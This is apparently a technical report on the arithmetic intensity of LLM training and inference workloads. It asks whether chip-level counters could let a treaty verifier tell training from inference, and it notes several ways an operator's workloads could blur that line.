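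### Longer contexts

In July 2026 Recasens and colleagues extended this work to newer models with grouped-query attention, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B. They varied the number of sequences, the length of the prompts and the length of the outputs separately. All three add to the active context, the total number of tokens in the caches that the chip has to read on each pass. *Mistral 7B* (2023) lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so the theory predicts an intensity of about 4. These are the measurements for Mistral-7B's attention kernel during the last decode pass:

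| Sequences | Tokens per sequence | Active context | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 3.95 | 1.79 | 28% |
| 4 | 2,304 | 9,216 | 3.79 | 3.27 | 53% |
| 34 | 512 | 17,408 | 3.87 | 4.25 | 68% |
| 4 | 16,640 | 66,560 | 3.97 | 5.61 | 87% |
| 258 | 512 | 132,096 | 3.96 | 5.89 | 92% |

The rows with 2,304 and 16,640 tokens are for long prompts, and long outputs gave almost identical results. The intensity stayed within about 5% of the prediction while the active context grew more than sixtyfold. Speed rose only because the kernel used more of the available bandwidth, and even the highest speed was 0.6% of the chip's peak. The caches close to the compute units hardly helped, and the larger one supplied at most 7% of the data requested from it. This supports the assumption that the chip fetches the KV cache from HBM on every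 pass.

Over the whole decode phase, which also includes the weight multiplications, memory-read bandwidth averaged close to 80% of its peak. Tensor-core activity averaged below 30% in every configuration.

The intensity of 3.8 to 4.0 is for attention alone, and a verifier's counters would not show it. Mistral-7B has about 7.25 billion weights and stores 65,536 numbers per token. For 258 sequences of 512 tokens, the formula for a whole pass gives an intensity of about 120. At 80% bandwidth, compute utilization would be about 16%, which fits the measured tensor activity. A verifier who set a threshold just above 4 because of these studies would classify ordinary large-batch decoding as training.

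The 64 GB H100 also made decode look more memory-bound than it would on most H100s. An intensity of 120 is 20% of the 64 GB version's ridge point, but 41% of the 80 GB version's. The same job would still be memory-bound on the 80 GB version, but by a much smaller margin and with about twice the compute utilization.

Neither study measured the kernels of a large model. The models in the 2025 work all fit on one GPU, and the kernel profiles in the extension cover only Mistral-7B and Granite-8B on a single H100. Recasens and colleagues also served Qwen-32B and Qwen-72B on two and four GPUs, and throughput levelled off there too, but we can't establish the cause without kernel profiles. Larger models tend to have higher ceilings. At 8,192 tokens, the ceiling for Llama 3 405B is about eleven times that for Llama 3 8B, so we can't assume that the margin seen in small models holds for the models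 most relevant to an international agreement.

The attention measurements should carry over better, because the ratio of arithmetic to bytes read depends on how many query heads share each key and value, not on the number of layers or weights. They apply to conventional multi-head and grouped-query attention with one new token per sequence. Recasens and colleagues say their performance model would need recalibrating for compressed KV caches and speculative decoding, which both change that ratio.

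## Why a training step is compute-bound, and which parts of training are not

Each time the chip fetches a weight in training, it can use that weight for thousands of tokens, so the matrix multiplications have a much higher arithmetic intensity than in decode. But other parts of a training step do very little arithmetic per byte, and a reinforcement learning run can spend most of its time on decode.

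### The matrix multiplications

Take the same feed-forward matrix of Llama 3 70B as before, 8,192 by 28,672, and suppose that one chip multiplies it by 8,192 tokens at 16 bits:

- The arithmetic comes to 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 28,672, or about 3.85 trillion FLOPs.
- The chip reads 134 MB of inputs and 470 MB of weights and writes 470 MB of results, or 1.07 GB in total.

The intensity is about 3,600 FLOP per byte, twelve times the H100's ridge point. At full speed, the arithmetic would take 3.9 milliseconds and the memory traffic would take 0.3 milliseconds. The same matrix had an intensity of 63 when the chip decoded for 64 sequences. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives a similar comparison for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, whose intensity rises from 124 to 2,730 when the input grows from 128 columns to 8,192.

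With this many tokens, the intensity is well below the token count because the inputs and results take up more memory than the weights. Adding tokens therefore raises the intensity less and less, and for the Llama matrix it levels off at about 6,400. Splitting the matrix over eight chips also lowers the intensity, to about 1,900, because each chip reads all the inputs but does only an eighth of the arithmetic.

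The backward pass does two matrix multiplications for each weight matrix. One multiplies the gradient of the layer's output by the weights to get the gradient for the previous layer. The other multiplies the layer's inputs by the gradient of the output to get the gradient for the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each takes as many FLOPs as the forward multiplication. Both also involve matrices of the same three sizes, so at 16 bits the intensity is again about 3,600. Many programs add the weight gradients to a running total at 32 bits, which means reading and writing four bytes per weight. That would lower the intensity of the second multiplication to about 1,550, still five times the ridge point.

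The arithmetic intensity of attention differs even more between decode and training. For training with a fused kernel, How To Scale Your Model derives an intensity of TG ÷ (G + 1), where T is the sequence length in tokens and G is the number of query heads per key-value head. For Llama 3 70B at 8,192 tokens, this is about 7,300, compared with 8 in decode. The training figure is roughly halved if the software skips the scores for later tokens, which the causal mask excludes.

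Mixture-of-experts models use each weight for fewer tokens, because they replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *LatentMoE* (2026) uses the example of a Qwen model that has 128 experts and sends each token to eight. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens, each expert receives 512 on average, and its 4,096 by 1,536 matrices have an intensity of about 350, only just above the H100's ridge point. Training software can raise the intensity by giving each chip a few experts and sending them tokens from many other chips. If 64 chips pool their tokens, each expert receives 32,768 and the intensity rises to about 1,080.

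### Compute utilization in real runs

Compute-bound training can still leave some of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Engineers usually report model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model needs. The figures below come from *MLSYSIM* (2026), *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), *InfraRSI* (2026), *Neurograf v1* (2026) and Pedersen and colleagues.

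| Training run | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | *MLSYSIM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark) | 1,024 H100s | 37% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| 608 jobs of one research group | 8 to 5,888 H100s each | 25% on average | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200s | 45% | *InfraRSI* |
| Models of 0.56 to 3.2 billion weights | 4 H100s | 48–52% | *Neurograf v1* |

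Some recent runs are well below these figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% when it counts the slow periods after restarts. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%, while those on 1,024 averaged 35%.

The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark used 8-bit arithmetic and reached 368 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak but 19% of its 8-bit peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also measures its 8-bit runs against the 16-bit peak, so a published percentage can be up to twice what a tensor-activity counter would show. The counter can also show more than the published figure, because MFU leaves out repeated work. Many programs save memory by discarding activations and rerunning the forward pass when they need them. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) counts 8 FLOPs per weight and token for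 such a step, compared with the usual 6. A chip that did this at 40% MFU would be running at about 53% of its peak.

Several things keep utilization down. Chips have to exchange gradients and activations over the network, and they wait if they have no other work to do. Large runs also split a model's layers among groups of chips, which pass small batches along like an assembly line. The last group is idle while the line fills, and the first is idle while it empties. With four groups and twelve small batches, each group works for 12 of 15 time slots and is idle for the other 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this loss at 15–25% for four groups, and communication at 10–15% on 64 GPUs. Heat and power limits also reduce clock speeds. At the speeds Pedersen and colleagues recorded, even an uninterrupted matrix multiplication could have reached only about 74% of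 peak.

It is harder to tell how much each cause contributes. *MLSYSIM*, a simulator, predicts 39% for Llama 3 405B, in line with the published range. But it assumes an efficiency of 42% and calculates only the further loss from pipeline gaps and communication between chips, so most of the shortfall remains unexplained.

Pipeline gaps and other waiting don't change the ratio of compute to bandwidth utilization, but memory-bound operations lower it.

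### Normalization and other element-wise operations

Between the matrix multiplications, a transformer rescales each token's numbers (normalization), adds the output of each block to its input, and applies a simple function to the numbers inside the feed-forward network. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies normalization and other element-wise operations as generally memory-bound. To normalize 8,192 tokens of 8,192 numbers each, the chip reads 134 MB, writes 134 MB and does a few operations per number, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte.

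These operations add little arithmetic but much more memory traffic. In one layer of Llama 3 70B, they would move about 2.7 GB in the forward pass if each ran as a separate kernel. Moving that data takes an H100 at least 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for the layer's weight multiplications at peak speed. The added traffic lowers the layer's average intensity, excluding the attention scores, from about 3,200 to about 2,000. That is still nearly seven times the ridge point, although repeat reads from HBM would lower the intensity further.

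Fusing the operations removes some of the traffic. *InfraRSI* combined fused kernels for normalization, position encoding and the feed-forward network with memory-saving settings. Together they made training 1.55 times as fast for one model and 1.73 times as fast for another, which implies that MFU was about 29% and 25% before the changes. The result doesn't separate the effect of fusion from that of the settings.

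Whether training is compute-bound also depends on the kind of model. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% when training a recommender system on Nvidia's A800 chips. Such models consist mostly of large lookup tables, with only a small part that multiplies matrices. A data centre may well train them, even though an agreement on superintelligence isn't concerned with them, so a verifier couldn't assume that all training there would show high compute utilization.

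### The optimizer update

The optimizer update has the lowest intensity of the main parts of a training step. Most language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. According to *Chronicals* (2026), the chip reads each weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. At 32 bits each, these seven reads and writes move 28 bytes per weight, and writing a 16-bit copy of the weight for the next forward pass brings the total to 30. *ZeRO-Infinity* gives about 32 bytes. The update needs roughly 15 FLOPs per weight, so its intensity is about half a FLOP per byte.

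How much this matters depends on the number of tokens in the step. As Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* points out, the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes grows with the batch, while the cost of the update stays the same. Nvidia's GB200 has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s and reached 1,048 TFLOP/s in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. At those speeds, a dense model would need the following times per weight:

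| Tokens per step | Forward and backward passes (picoseconds) | Optimizer update (picoseconds) | Update's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 23 | 3.75 | 14% |
| 32,768 | 188 | 3.75 | 2% |
| 4 million | 22,900 | 3.75 | 0.02% |

Large pretraining runs use millions of tokens per step, so the optimizer update takes a negligible share of each step. The share is somewhat larger in a mixture-of-experts model, because the optimizer updates all the weights but each token uses only some of them. For the Qwen model in LatentMoE, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, the share would be just under 0.2% at 4 million tokens per step.

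The table's figures also apply only if the chips divide the update. If 128 copies of the model split the 4 million tokens and each updated all of its own weights, each would process only about 32,000 tokens per update and the share would be 2%. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) avoids this duplication by giving each chip its own part of the optimizer's statistics.

Small models can spend longer on the update than it takes to move the data. *Chronicals* describes a model with 494 million weights, for which the standard software launches more than 6,000 separate kernels per update. The launches take 30 to 120 milliseconds, compared with 150 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes. An H100 could move the data in about 4 milliseconds. A verifier's counters would show the chip as mostly idle during the update.

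ZeRO-Infinity notes that the update comes after the forward and backward passes and can't overlap with them. A training chip therefore switches regularly between compute-bound and memory-bound work, which might also be visible in its power draw.

### Small batches and low-rank adaptation

With fewer tokens per step, the optimizer update can make the whole step memory-bound. The forward and backward passes read each weight twice and write its gradient once, which moves 6 bytes per weight at 16-bit precision. The Adam update moves another 30. A step on T tokens takes about 6T FLOPs per weight, so its average intensity is about 6T ÷ 36, or T/6 FLOPs per byte, ignoring the traffic for inputs and results. This comes to about 680 FLOPs per byte at 4,096 tokens and 85 at 512. On an H100, the step falls below the ridge point with fewer than about 1,800 tokens.

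Engineers had avoided such small batches partly because they believed training would become unstable. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that training works even with one sequence per step. They mainly had to adjust one of Adam's settings so that its average of squared gradients covered the same number of tokens as before. They trained a 30-million-weight model at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and got the best results with the smallest. A 1.3-billion-weight model also did better with one sequence per step than with the usual 512. Even plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages, matched the usual setup on this larger model.

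Even a batch of one contains a whole sequence, which had 512 tokens in the 30-million-weight experiments. Multiplying that many tokens by the large Llama matrix would still have an intensity of about 470. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the chip busy, which they put at several hundred tokens per chip, or a few thousand when training on one chip. The figure for one chip fits the estimate of 1,800. Plain gradient descent would lower the threshold, because the update moves about 6 bytes per weight and the average intensity is about T/2.

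These results matter most for fine-tuning, where memory capacity often limits the batch size. With everything stored at 32 bits, Adam needs 16 bytes per weight. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model with a batch size of one and an optimizer that stores far less data than Adam. An operator can therefore train at low arithmetic intensity for an ordinary reason, such as limited memory, and may be able to go much lower on purpose.

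Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also saves memory, by freezing the model's weights and training small additional matrices next to them. Only the added matrices need storage for gradients and statistics. In the backward pass, the chip still multiplies by the frozen weights to pass gradients back, but it doesn't calculate gradients for those weights, which cuts the arithmetic from 6 to 4 FLOPs per weight per token. The remaining multiplications are as compute-bound as before.

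LoRA's added matrices have low intensity, about 16 FLOP per byte at a rank of 16, but they account for a tiny part of the computation. Because the frozen weights need no update, the step moves only about 4 bytes for each of them, and its average intensity is close to T. At 512 tokens it would be several hundred, compared with 85 for full fine-tuning with Adam. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, but its computation is more like conventional large-batch training than that of full fine-tuning on a small batch.

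### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* describes three phases that most systems repeat, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 8,000 answers per step as typical for a model with 32 billion weights:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts by ordinary prefill and decode.
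2. Software or another model scores the answers.
3. The chips run forward and backward passes over the answers and update the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the forward and backward passes over finished answers are compute-bound, as in other training. Generating the answers is decode, and it takes up most of the training time for models trained to reason at length. The measurements below come from *History Rhymes* (2025), *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026) and the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

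| Workload | Share of time spent generating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 32,000 tokens or more allowed | over 95% | *History Rhymes* |
| Answers up to 16,000 tokens, mathematics | 91% | *History Rhymes* |
| Answers up to 16,000 tokens, code | 84% | *History Rhymes* |
| Two training setups for reasoning | 65–72% | *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* |
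| Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 58–71% | *EfficientRollout* |
| Long reasoning | 58% | *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* |
| Shorter, production-style answers | 49% | *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* |

The systems differ in models, hardware and software, so the table can't isolate the effect of answer length. But the share rose with answer length in both sources that varied it.

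Generation also becomes less efficient as it goes on. Short answers finish early, so the batch shrinks if the software waits for every answer before updating the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, EfficientRollout found that half the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. So for three-quarters of the generation phase, the chips were working on at most 1% of the answers. Decode will have had a low arithmetic intensity for most of that time, however large the batch was at the start.

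Counting FLOPs gives a very different picture from counting time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the system uses each generated token for one update, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, even when it takes nine-tenths of the time. It accounts for nearly all of the memory traffic, though. With an intensity of 30 for decode and 2,000 for the update, the average is

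(2 + 6) ÷ (2/30 + 6/2,000) ≈ 115 FLOP per byte

On an H100, this training run would be memory-bound on average. Its average intensity would reach the ridge point of 295 only if decode had an intensity of about 83. The ceiling for Llama 3 70B was 60 at 8,192 tokens of context, which is about the average context while a model writes a 16,000-token answer.

The forward and backward passes are therefore compute-bound, but reinforcement learning as a whole is not. A verifier who averages readings over a full reinforcement learning cycle could mistake it for large-batch inference. If the same chips handle both generation and training, readings taken every second would show the chips switching between them.

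*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final run for the 32-billion-weight base model of Olmo 3, an open family of models, took about 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into a reasoning model took another 97,000, mostly for reinforcement learning. About 92% of these GPU-hours therefore went to conventional training. But an operator who already has a capable model can skip that training and do only the reinforcement learning.

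The update phase processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOPs per weight per token, generating and training on them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. This is 1–2% of what the chips could have done in 97,000 GPU-hours, and a twentieth of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of existing models. A run of this kind could improve a model considerably and still be legal under their draft. A run that broke the limit would need to be about twenty times larger and would take millions of GPU-hours, most of which would look like inference.

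### Generating and updating on separate chips

Many systems give generation and updates to different chips, so that neither has to wait for the other to finish. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which the model goes on generating with slightly old weights while other chips calculate the next update. The division varies:

- *Olmo 3* (2025) used 64 H100s for updates and 160 for generation with its 32-billion-weight model.
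- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 8 GPUs for updates and 16 for generation.
- *Qwen-CUA* (2026) split 512 H200s equally.
- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of H200 servers for updates and a larger one for generation, fixed for the whole run.

The chips used for updates and those used for generation can be different types. *RollArt* (2025) recommends H800s for updates and H20s for generation, because H20s have ample memory bandwidth but much less arithmetic capacity than H800s. H20s can do most of the work in a training run, so a rule that treated them as inference chips would fail to count that work as training.

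A verifier cannot tell from arithmetic intensity that the generating chips are part of a training run, because those chips calculate no gradients. Morrison and colleagues describe this work as functionally identical to large-scale inference, but the draft treaty would still count it as training. One difference from inference is that the chips regularly receive new weights, which a verifier would have to look for in network traffic or memory contents.

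The updating chips have high arithmetic intensity only when they are working, and in the Olmo 3 run they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues put their average power at 130–220 watts, compared with about 600 watts for the generating chips, so a verifier who looked for training on the chips with the highest power draw would have picked the wrong group. Generation used 87% of the energy for the reasoning model's own post-training. *Olmo 3* reports that generation used about five times as much compute as updates, although 160 busy generating chips and 64 updating chips that were idle three-quarters of the time would give a ratio of ten. For the 7-billion-weight model, the paper gives a ratio of 14.

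An operator could also keep the two groups in different buildings. Qwen-CUA made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. A 16-bit copy of its 397 billion weights is about 800 GB, so sending one after every update would take a steady 15 gigabits per second or so. A verifier who monitored only the building with the generating chips would see only inference.

Other systems run both kinds of work on the same chips. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) alternated between them on 576 H100s, generating at 8 bits and training at 16, so the appropriate ridge point also changed between phases. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and updates on the same GPU at the same time, so chip-wide counters would blend the two, and faster readings would no longer separate them.

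## Prompt processing, the compute-bound part of inference

Prefill has an arithmetic intensity similar to that of the forward pass of a training step, because the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. A verifier can therefore treat high intensity as a sign of training only if inference is mostly decode.

### Why prefill resembles a training pass

In prefill, one read of the weights serves every token of the prompt. For the large feed-forward matrix of Llama 3 70B, a prompt of 4,000 tokens gives an intensity of about 2,460 FLOP per byte. Prefill reaches the H100's ridge point at 309 tokens, as decode does, but a single prompt of roughly 230 words can supply them all, instead of 309 simultaneous users. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives a similar threshold for the H100, about 256 tokens.

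Attention changes even more. How To Scale Your Model derives its intensity for ordinary multi-head attention as

intensity = ST ÷ (S + T)

where T is the number of new tokens and S is the number of tokens whose keys and values the chip reads. In decode, T is 1 and the intensity is close to 1. In prefill, S equals T, so the intensity is T/2, or 2,000 for a prompt of 4,000 tokens. It passes the ridge point at 480 tokens on a TPU v5e and at 590 on an H100. Grouped-query attention lowers the H100's threshold to about 330 tokens for Llama 3 70B, while skipping the masked scores roughly doubles it.

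In *QuantSpec*, Tiwari, Xi and colleagues (2025) work out how the whole model's intensity grows. With short prompts, the weight multiplications dominate, and intensity rises with both batch size and prompt length. Attention dominates when prompts are very long, and intensity then depends only on prompt length.

How To Scale Your Model calls prefill "almost identical to training" from a roofline standpoint. The backward pass and the optimizer update barely change the average intensity of a large training run, so they wouldn't help a verifier much in telling the two apart.

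### Inference that never decodes

Some inference consists of a single forward pass. A content filter reads a message and scores it, and a search engine's embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers for comparison with other documents. Neither generates text one token at a time, so a data centre that ran only such models would have no decode to lower its average arithmetic intensity.

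Image classification works the same way. A common type of vision transformer cuts a small image into 196 patches and treats each as a token, so a batch of 32 images has 6,272 tokens. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, a typical size in such models, the intensity is about 725. This is lower than for a large language model because the matrices are smaller, but still more than twice the H100's ridge point.

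### One request, with and without a cached prompt

Most requests to a chatbot involve both prefill and decode. Suppose Llama 3 70B receives a prompt of 4,000 tokens and writes an answer of 400. The server prefills the prompt without batching it with others, then decodes the answer in a batch of 64 similar requests, so this request accounts for 1/64 of each read of the weights. The average context during decode is 4,200 tokens.

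Many servers can skip part of the prefill. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have identical KV caches up to the point where they differ. With prefix caching, the server keeps the cache from the earlier prompt and processes only the new tokens. Conversations often allow this because each prompt repeats everything so far and adds a new message.

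| Work | Arithmetic (trillion FLOPs) | Memory traffic (GB) | Intensity (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 4,000 tokens | 560 | 140 | 4,000 |
| Decode of 400 tokens | 60 | 1,425 | 42 |
| Whole request | 620 | 1,565 | about 400 |
| Prefill with 3,600 tokens cached | 56 | 141 | about 400 |
| Whole request with 3,600 tokens cached | 116 | 1,566 | about 75 |

Without caching, the request averages about 400 FLOP per byte, above the H100's ridge point of 295. With 90% of the prompt in the cache, it averages about 75, though the user gets the same answer. If everything else stays the same, its average falls below the ridge point once about 28% of the prompt comes from the cache.

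These figures leave out attention in prefill, which would add about 3% to the arithmetic. They also leave out the traffic for intermediate results, which, without kernel fusion, could lower the uncached request's average intensity to about 360 and its prefill intensity to about 1,700. Both would still be above the ridge point.

Whether this request is "mostly decode" depends on what we count. For the next table, we assume eight H100s run at peak arithmetic speed in prefill and peak bandwidth in decode.

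| Measure | Prefill's share, nothing cached | Prefill's share, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 48% |
| Memory traffic | 9% | 9% |
| Chip time | 57% | 12% |
| Time the user waits | 2% | 0.2% |

The uncached request takes slightly more chip time in prefill than in decode, even though the user waits about 0.07 seconds for prefill and 3.4 seconds for decode. This is because each decode pass serves 64 users, while this prefill serves only one. Chip time is the more relevant measure for a verifier, who monitors chips.

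### Mixing the phases or separating them

The simplest servers alternate between prefill and decoding. Whenever a new prompt arrives, the chips stop decoding to prefill it, which pauses everyone else's answers. There are two common ways to avoid these pauses.

Chunked prefill cuts a long prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decode pass, so the same read of the weights serves both the new prompt and the answers in progress. A server decoding for 64 users generates 64 tokens per pass. If their requests resemble the uncached example, with ten times as much input as output, the server has to prefill an average of 640 prompt tokens per pass to keep up. It then runs 704 tokens through the weights instead of 64, and the average intensity rises from 42 to about 435. With only 256 prompt tokens in the pass, the average intensity would be about 200.

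The operator can therefore move individual passes across the ridge point by changing the chunk size. Chunked prefill also makes more frequent readings less useful, because even a single pass contains both prefill and decode work.

The other approach, often called disaggregation, is to put prefill and decode on different chips. *Callo* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one group of GPUs processes prompts and sends the KV caches over the network to another group, which generates the answers. The operator can then resize each group separately. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) states that this separation "has rapidly become the industry standard".

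This makes the decode chips easier for a verifier to recognize, because their average no longer includes any prefill. But the prefill chips now run only compute-bound inference. For the uncached example, an operator would need about four prefill chips for every three decode chips, if both ran at full speed. A verifier who flagged every chip above the ridge point would flag more than half of an honest operator's chips. With 90% of each prompt cached, that share would be about an eighth.

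### Chips sold for one phase

Operators can use the same kind of GPU for both phases. Liu describes a deployment by the research group LMSYS and the company Ant Group that runs both phases on H20s and divides the model among the chips differently for each. The H20's low ridge point makes it an unlikely choice for prefill.

*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) uses simulations to search for the best hardware for each phase. When arithmetic speed and memory could vary separately, prefill mostly got the fastest arithmetic and the smallest memory available. With the options limited to existing GPUs, the search selected the H100 for 31 of 32 assignments, including the decode ones.

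Huawei has started to sell the kind of specialized chip that the simulations favoured. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced two versions of the company's Ascend 950 with the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. According to Epoch AI, their memory bandwidths are 1.6 TB/s and 4 TB/s, respectively. Both peak at 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, so their ridge points are 625 and 250 FLOP per byte.

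Epoch AI explains the split mainly by a shortage of HBM in China. Slower memory slows prefill less, so Huawei could use a more readily available type for the 950PR and save its HBM for the 950DT. The 950PR was in mass production by early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of them that year, half of its expected output of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes a card with this chip that Huawei markets for prefill.

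Huawei groups training with decode, which is almost the reverse of what the roofline might suggest. Xu's reason is that both need high bandwidth, to memory and between chips. But a training job at 2,000 FLOP per byte would be compute-bound on either version, so slower memory alone wouldn't stop anyone from training on 950PRs. A verifier who found chips sold for prefill would have an innocent explanation for high intensity, but no proof that the operator uses them only for prefill.

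Nvidia's plans are less clear. NVIDIA (2025) announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for processing very long contexts. In 2026 it was missing from the company's line-up, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* reported that a similar product might follow with a later generation. Later reports conflict:

- 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's claim that Nvidia has revived the chip for production in early 2027.
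- HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the cancellation in November.

Kuo also claims that processing input accounts for more than half of current inference work and that Nvidia recommends one CPX for every ordinary Rubin GPU. Both figures are close to the uncached example, but they are an analyst's claims, not measurements.

### What published traffic shows

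The largest public record of requests suggests that inputs are much longer than outputs. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6.12 billion requests that a commercial platform received between April 2025 and April 2026. They contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.52 trillion output tokens, a ratio of 14 to 1. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens, so the 70B example has less input than average.

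The ratio also varied between models and over time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, produced longer answers than most. MiniMax-M2.5, which many customers used for coding and agents, had long inputs and short outputs. Over the year, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to below 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. A threshold that fitted the platform's traffic at the start of the year might not have fitted it at the end.

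Nixon and colleagues also found that users spend most of their waiting time on decode. Prefill can still take up a large share of chip time, as in the 70B example, because many users share each decode pass.

The input count includes cached tokens, which need no new prefill. The platform recorded cached tokens only for the last two months. Most requests in that period reused either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, so an average hit rate would describe few of them. Long prompts, which need the most prefill when nothing is cached, tended to have less reuse than short ones. These data come from one platform that mostly serves openly available models, and the biggest AI companies may see different traffic.

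Coding agents have even longer inputs, but reuse most of them. An agent works in a loop, in which the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model receives the whole history again with the result at the end. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 357,000 such steps from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

| Tokens | Total (billions) | Median per step |
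|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 52.6 | about 119,000 |
| Input that needed prefill | 2.34 | 875 |
| Output | 0.187 | 214 |

The cache supplied 95.7% of the input. Even so, the chips prefilled 12.5 tokens for every token they generated, because the agents wrote so little. At the median, the ratio was about 4 to 1. The overall ratio was higher because a few steps with 10,000 or more new tokens accounted for over 70% of the prefill.

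Many of those long prefills reprocessed earlier text. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Most misses came after the agent finished a task and the developer took so long to reply that the server deleted the cache. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers three agent services in production, also reports that sessions spend far more time idle than running.

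Using separate chips for prefill and decode may add to the repeated prefill. With some models, including Claude, the servers usually prefilled the model's own previous output again at the next step. Zhu and colleagues suspect the decode chips discard the keys and values of the tokens they generate. This would be consistent with *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, which notes that the main serving programs send caches from prefill chips to decode chips but never back.

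For the median step on Llama 3 70B, a server with eight 80 GB H100s has room for 12 sequences of this length, and the average intensity is about 45. Prefill still accounts for most of the arithmetic, but generating 214 tokens means reading each sequence's 39 GB cache 214 times. A model with a smaller cache per token would have a higher average intensity.

A cache miss raises the intensity sharply. In Claude Code steps with almost nothing in the cache, the median prefill was about 78,000 tokens. With the same output length, such a step would average well over 1,000 FLOP per byte on the 70B model. An agent service's intensity could therefore be far below the H100's ridge point while the developers using it work steadily, and far above it when many of them return from lunch and their caches have expired.

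A verifier could allow for this by predicting the intensity from the number of input, cached and output tokens. But those counts come from the operator's serving software, so an operator hiding training could report more uncached input than the chips processed.

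## Large batches, new attention designs and speculative decoding

In ordinary decode, a chip's compute units spend most of their time waiting for data. Operators have paid for those units, so engineers try to keep them busy. They can decode more sequences at once, store less data per token in the KV cache, or process several tokens of each sequence in one pass. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), an operator who wants to use a chip fully should bring the arithmetic intensity of every layer close to the ridge point. Engineers are therefore trying to remove the memory bottleneck that a verifier might use to recognize decode.

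### Offline generation

Some decoding jobs have no user waiting for the output, such as writing synthetic training data, labeling large collections of documents or answering thousands of test questions. Only total throughput matters in these jobs, so the operator can make the batch as large as memory allows. *PAPI* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server with 1,280 GB of memory that could hold 854 requests at once, but would have to cut the batch to 22 to meet a response-time limit of 30 milliseconds.

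With a dense model and short contexts, a large batch is enough to make decode compute-bound. For Llama 3 70B, the formula for a whole pass gives the following batch sizes for reaching the H100's ridge point of 295 FLOP per byte:

| Average context (tokens) | Sequences needed | Memory for weights and caches (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 356 | 170 |
| 512 | 450 | 215 |
| 1,024 | 945 | 457 |
| 1,400 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
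| 1,490 or more | no batch is large enough | – |

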